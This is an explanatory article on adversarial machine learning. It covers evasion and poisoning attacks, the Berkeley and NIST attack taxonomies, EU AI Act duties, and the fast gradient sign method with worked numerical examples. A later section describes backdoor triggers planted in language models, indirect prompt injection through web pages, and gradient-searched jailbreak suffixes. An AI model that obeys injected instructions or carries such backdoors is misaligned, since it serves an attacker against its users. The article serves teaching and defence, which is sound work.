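# Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning: Gradient-Based Attacks, Physical Adversarial Examples and Corrupted Training Data

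## How an image classifier learns and what its gradient says

Evasion and poisoning attacks are deliberate attempts to make a machine learning model go wrong. An evasion attacker alters an input to a finished model, while a poisoning attacker tampers with the training that produces it. Computer scientists have studied such attacks since about 2004, at first on spam filters and detectors of malicious files. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when a team mostly from Google reported that changes too faint for people to notice could make an image-recognition network label a school bus an ostrich. Many of the attacks use the gradient, a quantity from calculus that engineers also use to train these models.

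### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255. A colour picture has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, uses pictures of this size to introduce classifiers.

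An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each class it covers. The result depends on the function's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Batra, in lecture slides on linear classification, works through a very small case: a picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and one added constant, the bias. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

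0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum gives 437.9 for dog, with weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and a bias of 3.2. It gives 60.75 for ship, with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3 and a bias of −1.2. The slide's figure for ship, 61.95, leaves out the bias.

Scores like these are awkward to compare, so programs usually divide the pixel values by 255 beforehand, which puts them between 0 and 1, and then convert the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With scaled pixels and the same weights, the scores become 0.72, 4.90 and −0.96, and softmax gives 1.5% for cat, 98.2% for dog and 0.3% for ship.

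A deep neural network chains many steps of this kind. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer's scores go through softmax as before.

### Lowering the loss

If the four-pixel picture shows a cat, the classifier is badly wrong. The error is usually measured with cross-entropy loss, which the course notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) define as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.21 for the 1.5% that the model gives to cat. The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pictures, often with an extra term that discourages large weights.

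Training lowers this number by small changes to the weights. For each weight there is a rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to its rate. In the four-pixel classifier the rate has a short formula: take the probability for the class, subtract 1 if the class is the correct one, and multiply by the pixel's value. (For a bias, multiply by 1.) The cat weights therefore go up and the dog weights go down, most of all the weights attached to the brightest pixel. With a step size of 0.5, three steps are enough to change the answer:

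| Training steps | Cat | Dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 98.2% | 4.21 |
| 1 | 8.7% | 90.6% | 2.44 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 64.6% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.45 |

Training uses a large collection of labelled pictures, because a model trained on only one would be useless on any other. Each step uses the gradient averaged over a small batch drawn from the collection, and training repeats this many thousands of times. Wehrwein teaches this procedure as stochastic gradient descent in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*. Engineers then measure accuracy on test pictures not used in training.

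After training, developers usually fix the weights and deploy the model, which then turns pictures into probabilities without changing. An attacker at this stage can change only the picture, whereas one who can alter the training data can influence the weights. Some systems, including many spam filters, retrain on what they receive, so an attacker can influence their weights even after deployment. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on the open-source filter SpamBayes, using spam messages filled with ordinary dictionary words. After training on those messages as spam, SpamBayes began to treat the same words in legitimate mail as signs of spam. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 would have made the filter useless to most users.

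### The gradient with respect to the pixels

In a deep network, no short formula gives the gradient for all the weights, so programs compute it with backpropagation. This algorithm starts from the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying rates of change according to the chain rule of calculus. The backward pass can end at the weights or continue to the input.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote out the second calculation for a small network with a single output g between 0 and 1. Between input and output sits one layer of hidden units. Unit k computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight vₖᵢ on input i, and an S-shaped function squashes that sum into a value δₖ between 0 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the δₖ, with weights wₖ, squashed in the same way. The rate at which g changes with input xᵢ is

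∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ.

Each term in the sum corresponds to one route from the input to the output. In each term, vₖᵢ is the strength of the connection into hidden unit k, wₖ is the strength of the connection out of it, and the two z(1 − z) factors are the slopes of the squashing function at the hidden unit and at the output. When the output is very close to 0 or 1, the slope there is almost zero, which makes the whole gradient almost zero and can leave an attacker without a direction to follow.

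Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels. Engineers train the classifier by using the weight gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses the pixel gradient, called the input gradient, to alter the picture so that the loss rises.

After its three training steps, the four-pixel classifier has an input gradient of (0.26, −0.18, 0.62, −0.74). Brightening the third pixel by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.0062, and darkening the fourth by the same amount would raise it by about 0.0074. An attacker who wants the model to stop classifying the picture as "cat" would brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second and fourth. These rates are exact only at the original picture and become less accurate as the changes to it grow.

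### Measuring a perturbation

The change that an attacker adds to a picture is called a perturbation. One example that follows the signs above is (+8, −8, +8, −2) on the 0 to 255 scale. The fourth pixel can drop by only 2 because its value is 2 and brightness cannot go below zero. Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, and most work on images uses one of two norms.

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the entries, add them and take the square root. Here that is √(64 + 64 + 64 + 4) = √196 = 14.
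- The max norm, also written L∞, is the largest change to any single value, regardless of sign. Here it is 8.

Both norms shrink by a factor of 255 on the 0 to 1 scale, to 0.055 and 0.031. The damage in this example is slight, with the probability of cat dropping from 64% to 61% and the loss rising from 0.45 to 0.49.

The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Changing only one pixel by 14 also gives an L2 norm of 14, but a max norm of 14 instead of 8. The difference between the norms is much larger when the change is spread over a larger picture. If every one of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour picture moves by 8, the max norm is still 8, while the L2 norm is 443, or 1.74 on the 0 to 1 scale.

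An attack experiment normally sets a budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest norm the perturbation may have. Papers use different pixel scales. A max-norm budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in the survey *Wild Patterns* that these two norms suit pictures because an attack can spread slight changes over all the pixels without people noticing. Neither norm measures visibility, though. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but the norm of the difference can be very large.

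Most experiments on images use three public datasets:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training, as grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels (784 values).
- CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, in colour at 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training pictures.

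### From spam filters to deep networks

The first classifiers to face determined opponents were spam filters. A simple spam filter works like the four-pixel classifier, with words in place of pixels. Each word has a weight, and the filter marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Biggio (2025) gives an example in the lecture *Wild Patterns*. A message with the words "start", "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" scores +6 and goes to the spam folder. The spammer respells the first two as "st4rt" and "b4ng", which have no weight, and adds "campus", whose weight is −4. The new score is −1, and the message gets through. The input gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, so a spammer who knows which words have the largest weights also knows where the gradient is largest.

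Spammers were evading filters before researchers analysed the practice. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, reported that spammers had defeated once-effective filters by inserting "non-spam" words and stray punctuation, and that people had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. They modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message, and built a filter that anticipates the successful change with the smallest penalty.

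Spammers seldom see a filter's weights, so the practical difficulty was guessing them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) described a 2004 test in which adding random words got only 0.04% of messages past a filter. A second attempt did better because each message contained a remote image that revealed whether the recipient had received it. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a short list of words that worked. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

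Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested two kinds of filter trained on half a million Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better, and with the best source, fewer than 150 of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter. When the attacker could send test messages and see how the filter classified them, 30 words were enough. Frequent retraining weakened the attacks in preliminary tests.

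All these filters added up weights, and some researchers hoped that a more complicated function would be harder to fool. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, seemed to have evidence for this. They took the file that their detector rated most confidently as harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The accuracy of a linear detector fell to about 50%. A nonlinear detector missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28 before the attack, and Šrndić and Laskov attributed its resistance to the nonlinearity.

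That inference was mistaken because the attack did not use the nonlinear function's own slope. Biggio and Roli recall asking which features matter most to such a function and realising that its gradient gives the answer. In the 2013 experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add keywords to a malicious PDF file but could not remove any, because removal might break the file. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions chosen by following the gradient were nearly always enough. Nonlinear detectors of the type that Šrndić and Laskov had trusted took more additions but could also be evaded. Small neural networks were the hardest to evade at first because, as the formula above shows, their gradient was close to zero over much of their range. Adding a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones allowed the attack to make progress again. Biggio and Roli recount that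 Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method themselves and found nonlinear PDF detectors vulnerable.

The subject became famous through research that was not about security. To understand what deep networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Their search, which used the L-BFGS optimisation method, instead found perturbations that people could barely see. One of the networks was AlexNet, winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, and it classified every altered photograph shown for it in the paper as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. This is a root mean square,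 the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

A small MNIST network with a test error of 1.5% misclassified every digit after adversarial perturbations that averaged 0.065, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. Even when random noise made the digits hard for people to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Some of the adversarial digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

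Biggio describes this work as an independent rediscovery. The record supports him on the method, since both groups altered inputs by following a gradient and the malware researchers published in the same year. But the malware researchers have a stake in who was first, and their paper had not shown that a leading image classifier would fail on pictures that looked unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues could not explain this failure. They suggested that adversarial examples might occupy pockets of extremely low probability, too rare to turn up in a test set yet close to almost every ordinary picture, and they left open how common such pockets are.

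## Kinds of attack: by stage, goal, access and knowledge

A spammer who writes "st4rt" for "start" can get past a filter that never changes. Emailing dictionary words to the spam filter SpamBayes has no effect until someone trains the filter on those emails. Security researchers record such differences in a threat model, which sets out when attackers act, what they want, what they can alter and how much they know about the system. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, since any machine learning model will fail against someone who can rewrite its weights.

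### Causative and exploratory attacks

The usual way of sorting these attacks goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, restated and extended it. The taxonomy has three axes:

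- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data and so changes the classifier, while an exploratory attack leaves the classifier as it is and works through the inputs sent to it.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful input past the system, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as all spam.

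With two options on each axis, there are eight combinations. Adding innocent words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack, as were most of the attacks spammers used in practice, according to Huang and colleagues. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. It also has a targeted version, the focused attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one legitimate email the victim is expecting and sends spam containing them. A filter trained on that spam will probably block the expected message. A dishonest business owner could use this to keep a competitor from receiving orders.

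Causative attacks can also target integrity. Huang and colleagues studied a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. An attacker who adds traffic along the route they plan to flood while the detector is learning can make the later flood look normal. In one version, the attacker increased the added traffic by 1% to 15% a week. Faster increases made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

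The same researchers described the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know which one, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for altering the inputs the trained classifier will receive. The defender then trains the classifier and runs it on those inputs. An exploratory attacker can only alter inputs, whereas a causative attacker may also corrupt the training data.

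The Berkeley definitions suit detectors, which can make only two kinds of mistake, missing a threat or raising a false alarm. A network that labels a school bus an ostrich has done neither, so image classifiers needed broader definitions.

### Stages and goals in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks that now serves as a common reference and is voluntary guidance. As of mid-November 2026, the latest edition listed on NIST's website was the March 2025 report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on a page containing part of the report's index of attacks and left the correction for a future revision.

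Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. For predictive systems, they keep the idea behind the influence axis but describe it as the stage when the attacker acts, either training or deployment.

Their definitions of the goals are wider than the Berkeley ones. An integrity violation forces the system to give answers that suit the attacker, which covers misread photographs as well as missed spam. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. Poisoning can cause a breakdown by ruining accuracy, and an energy-latency attack can cause one by sending a trained model inputs that make it use far more time and electricity than usual.

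The remaining goal, which Huang and colleagues had already added to the Berkeley scheme, is to compromise privacy. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training records or infer facts about the dataset as a whole. None of them makes the model err, so they are neither evasion nor poisoning. However, a privacy attack called model extraction can help with evasion. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to recover information about the model's weights or to build a close copy, which can then help in designing adversarial examples.

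The word "targeted" has two meanings. Targeted poisoning, in line with the Berkeley usage, changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. In evasion research, a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, as when Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet classify every picture as "ostrich". An untargeted evasion attack accepts any wrong answer.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker may be able to add or change some training examples without controlling their labels. For example, a malware author can upload files to a service that collects training samples, but antivirus software labels them as malicious or benign. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a label limit, although they list it among six attacker capabilities, and they call poisoning under it clean-label poisoning.

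The other capabilities during training are control of the training data itself, the model and the source code. Model control means changing the weights directly. An attacker with source code control may only need to tamper with the random number generator, since training relies on random choices. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues cite, manipulating those choices alone reduced accuracy on selected classes. After deployment, an attacker may control the inputs or have query access, which is the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers.

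The table lists what the main attacks require. A backdoor (fourth row) is behaviour that the attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker must control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | The inputs that the model is to get wrong | A wrong answer on each altered input |
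| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, often including labels | Poor accuracy on inputs in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, sometimes including labels | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and deployment | Part of the training data, and later the inputs that carry the trigger | The attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger |
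| Model poisoning | Training, or before the victim obtains the model | The weights, or updates to them | Poor accuracy, chosen errors or a backdoor |

Evasion is the only one of these attacks that doesn't require the attacker to influence training. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it does require this, though they also warn that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Availability poisoning is also easy to notice, because it lowers the accuracy that operators already monitor.

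### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

Vassilev and colleagues define full knowledge inconsistently. Their general definition includes the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the data has only grey-box knowledge. In their discussion of evasion, knowing the network's structure and weights is enough for a white-box attack. The narrower definition suits evasion because backpropagation can compute the input gradient from the structure, the weights and the picture alone. An attacker who poisons training data cannot know the final weights, which do not exist yet, and has more use for the rest of the dataset and the details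 of the training procedure.

The label can also overstate what an attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues class the poisoning of SpamBayes as white-box because the attackers knew the algorithm, the training data and the model. But Huang and colleagues, some of whom helped design the attack, point out that the attacker only needs to know the victim's language and can send its entire vocabulary. Knowing which words the victim's mail contains mainly lets the attacker send shorter messages. A threat model should therefore record the knowledge an attack requires, which may be less than the experimenters had.

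Researchers study white-box attacks to learn how well a system withstands the best-informed opponent, including one who knows which defences it uses. Real attackers often rely on much less knowledge of the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which mimic real websites to steal passwords. The detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and the researchers saw no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

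### Four attacks classified

Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs, including stop signs, to make a classifier misread them. This is an evasion attack because the model is already trained, and its goal is an integrity violation because the attacker wants a wrong answer. The attacker controls the sign but not the image file, since the camera, the light and the viewing angle also affect the pixels that reach the model. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack as white-box. Its designers used knowledge of a model to work out where to place the stickers, but anyone could then put them up without access to a model.

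Spam sent to a filter that retrains on it is harder to classify by stage, because the same message can be first an input and later a training example. It is evasion if the spammer worded it to reach the inbox, and poisoning if the spammer worded it to change how the filter treats later mail, even though the filter is already in service. The dictionary attack is poisoning aimed at availability, but attackers can also aim at integrity. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its classifier so that other malicious messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues group this case with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours because users had poisoned it.

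A pair of sunglasses that fools a face-recognition system may be part of either a poisoning attack or an evasion attack. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers poisoned such systems so that ordinary objects, including sunglasses and earrings, became triggers. This kind of attack, called a backdoor, works only if altered photographs have entered the training set beforehand. Another team used evasion, printing eyeglass frames with a pattern designed to mislead a system without altering its training data. Inspecting the training data could uncover the sunglasses backdoor but would not help against the printed frames.

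A malicious update in federated learning is an example of model poisoning. Federated learning lets many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. Whoever controls a client can send any numbers at all. Suppose that a server averages the updates from ten clients, and that nine honest ones would each raise a certain weight by 0.1. If the tenth sends −1.9, the average is

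(9 × 0.1 − 1.9) / 10 = −0.1,

and the weight goes down instead of up. The attacker has changed the model without having to find training examples that would produce the change.

In federated learning, an attacker who controls some of the clients can target either the availability or the integrity of the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues report that ruining the model's accuracy usually requires controlling a large share of the clients. To cause errors on only a few chosen inputs, a compromised client can replace its honest update with one built for that purpose. Attackers can plant backdoors in the same way, but most fade unless the compromised clients keep taking part. Backdoors last longer in weights that the model uses little. A server can discard updates that look abnormal, but an attacker can search for an update that does the damage while looking normal.

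### Backdoors and prompt injection

Backdoor attacks are hard to classify by stage. Vassilev and colleagues classify them as poisoning, but note that they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The Berkeley game accommodates them more easily because it allows a causative attacker to corrupt both.

The double requirement is not absolute either. An attacker who controls the training program can plant a backdoor without supplying any data. With a language model, the trigger may be a word that ordinary users type anyway, so the attacker need not do anything after training. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack in which a trigger phrase makes a model summarise text incorrectly, but they class it as targeted poisoning. The line between backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning is therefore less firm for language models than for image classifiers.

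Prompt injection is a problem for the scheme because a large language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single body of text. An attacker can therefore put instructions where the developer expected only data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on behalf of a user, who is often the victim. For example, the attacker might write on a page that the chatbot is not allowed to use its search tool, so that the user loses part of the service.

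Prompt injection is close to evasion in stage and access, because the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. For indirect injection, Vassilev and colleagues add a capability called resource control, which means control of outside material that the model takes in. The cause of the failure is different, though. An altered photograph fools a classifier because the classifier responds to changes that people miss or ignore. People can read and understand an injected instruction, and the model fails because it follows text from someone who has no authority over it. An injected instruction also does not have to resemble an original version, so a perturbation budget does not apply.

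Some attacks on language models are a form of evasion. Attackers can use gradient search, much as they would against a classifier, to find a string of characters to append to a prompt. A string found on an openly available model may also work on a closed one. One common purpose is a jailbreak, which makes a model produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a fourth goal, misuse, which applies only to generative systems. Prompt injection in plain language is better treated as a separate problem, because a model made insensitive to small perturbations could still follow an attacker's instructions.

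### The names in European law

The European Union's AI Act also lists these attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, as it stood in April 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", providers must take measures against four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, defined as attempts to manipulate the training data;
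- model poisoning, defined as attempts to manipulate pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, defined as inputs designed to cause a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, which the article does not define.

The article also lists "model flaws", although a flaw is something an attacker exploits, not an attack. *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, repeats the wording almost exactly.

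The legal definition of model poisoning is narrower than NIST's. It covers a company downloading a tampered model and training it further, but not a malicious update in federated learning, which is neither training data nor a pre-trained component. Such an update would have to come under the general duty of resilience. The law doesn't name backdoors, though most would count as one of the two kinds of poisoning. It doesn't name prompt injection either, and lawyers could argue over whether a model that follows an injected instruction has made a "mistake".

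Researchers and lawmakers also use the word "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning the word covers both attacks and accidents, such as a change in the kind of data a model receives. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with errors and faults under robustness but puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.

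These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

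## The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues found their faint perturbations in 2013 by solving a separate optimisation problem for each picture, which was slow. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). This attack computes the input gradient once and takes a single step. They concluded from its success that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums, a conclusion that researchers still dispute.

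### Deriving the step

Let x be the picture, y its correct class and J(x, y) the loss. The attacker wants a perturbation δ that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible, while no single value changes by more than ε. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the attacker uses a first-order expansion. If g is the input gradient at x, with one entry for each of the n pixel values, then

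J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

This replaces the loss surface with its tangent plane at x. Only the sum depends on δ, so the attacker maximises the sum.

Under a max-norm budget, each value may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do, so the attacker can treat each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every value gives

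δ = ε · sign(g),

where the sign function turns positive entries into +1 and negative ones into −1 and leaves zeros alone. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, a sum known as the L1 norm. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because holding it back would not let any other pixel move further.

An L2 budget changes the answer because the pixels now share one allowance: the squares of all the changes may add up to at most ε². Moving a pixel that hardly affects the loss uses up allowance that would do more damage elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm of the gradient, and it reaches this value when δ points in the same direction as g:

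δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

Each pixel then moves in proportion to its gradient.

### The algorithm

The max-norm attack takes four steps:

1. Run the picture through the model and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to obtain g.
3. Add ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every value with a negative one.
4. Clip the result to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

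The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a training step on one picture. It can therefore quickly produce adversarial examples for training, a use that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced the method.

Clipping keeps the altered image displayable but removes part of the perturbation, since a black pixel cannot get darker. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes clipping as an option in CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks. The report's formula for FGSM omits the sign function, apparently by mistake. Without that function, the step is proportional to the gradient, so it can exceed ε at some pixels and barely change others.

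For an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives a targeted version:

x′ = x − ε · sign(g_target),

where g_target is the gradient of the loss computed as if the target class were correct. The minus sign makes the step lower this loss, which raises the probability of the target. The target can be a random class or the one that the model considers least likely.

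### A worked example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for two classes. It computes one weighted sum, the score s, and converts it into the probability of class 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Take weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, no bias, and an input of (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) that belongs to class 1. The score is

2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7,

which gives a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40. The gradient with respect to each input is the probability minus 1, here −0.33, multiplied by that input's weight. With ε = 0.2, the attack proceeds as follows:

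| Weight | Original input | Gradient of the loss | Change | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.66 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | +0.33 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 0.3 | +0.66 | +0.2 | 0.5 |

All four altered values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping changes nothing. The new score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.5. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.38, and the classifier now predicts class 0. The score has dropped by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

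The first-order expansion predicts a loss of 0.80 after the attack, but the true loss is 0.97 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses this gap, here 0.17, to measure how far a model is from being linear. The gap does not weaken the attack here. The score is exactly linear in the inputs, and the loss rises whenever the score falls, so no other perturbation within the budget could raise the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the method exact for logistic regression.

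The perturbation in the table has an L2 norm of 0.4. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.4 would instead choose about (−0.25, +0.13, −0.13, +0.25), which lowers the score by 1.26, slightly more than the perturbation in the table does. However, it would exceed the max-norm limit of 0.2 on the first and last inputs.

### Many small changes

With only four inputs, an attacker could change the classifier's answer by guessing, without using a gradient. There are 16 ways to move every input up or down by 0.2, and three of them change the answer. Guessing stops working when there are many more inputs.

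Suppose a linear classifier for pictures the size of MNIST digits has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.25. Each pixel can move the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The attack changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. A score of 4.9, or 99.3% confidence in the correct class, would drop to −4.9, or 0.7%.

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the change is √784 × 0.0125 = 0.35, and the confidence stays at about 99%. For weights of equal size, the attack is √n times as powerful as random noise with the same max norm, a factor of 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that random noise did far less harm than smaller adversarial perturbations.

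### Results in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on undefended classifiers, including a softmax classifier without hidden layers and maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Test data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
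| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

These budgets are not directly comparable. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or 64 of the 255 brightness levels, and people can easily see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that an MNIST pixel in effect records only ink or no ink, and that people could still read the digits. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pictures to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range. The paper's best-known example, a faint perturbation, comes from a single demonstration in which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Its budget was 0.007, about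 the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

### The linear explanation

The rare pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested as an explanation would require a function that twists sharply. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, in four steps:

- A weighted sum of many inputs can change a great deal when each input changes slightly. The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, while the max norm of the perturbation does not.
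- Deep networks behave much like weighted sums, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easier to train.
- A perturbation designed for a linear model should therefore also fool a deep network.
- Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one of them will often fool others.

The main evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly was that an attack treating them as linear worked. A maxout network's scores for one digit also changed in nearly straight lines as ε increased, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε instead of appearing in isolated spots. Averaging twelve maxout networks still left an error rate of 91.1%, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks.

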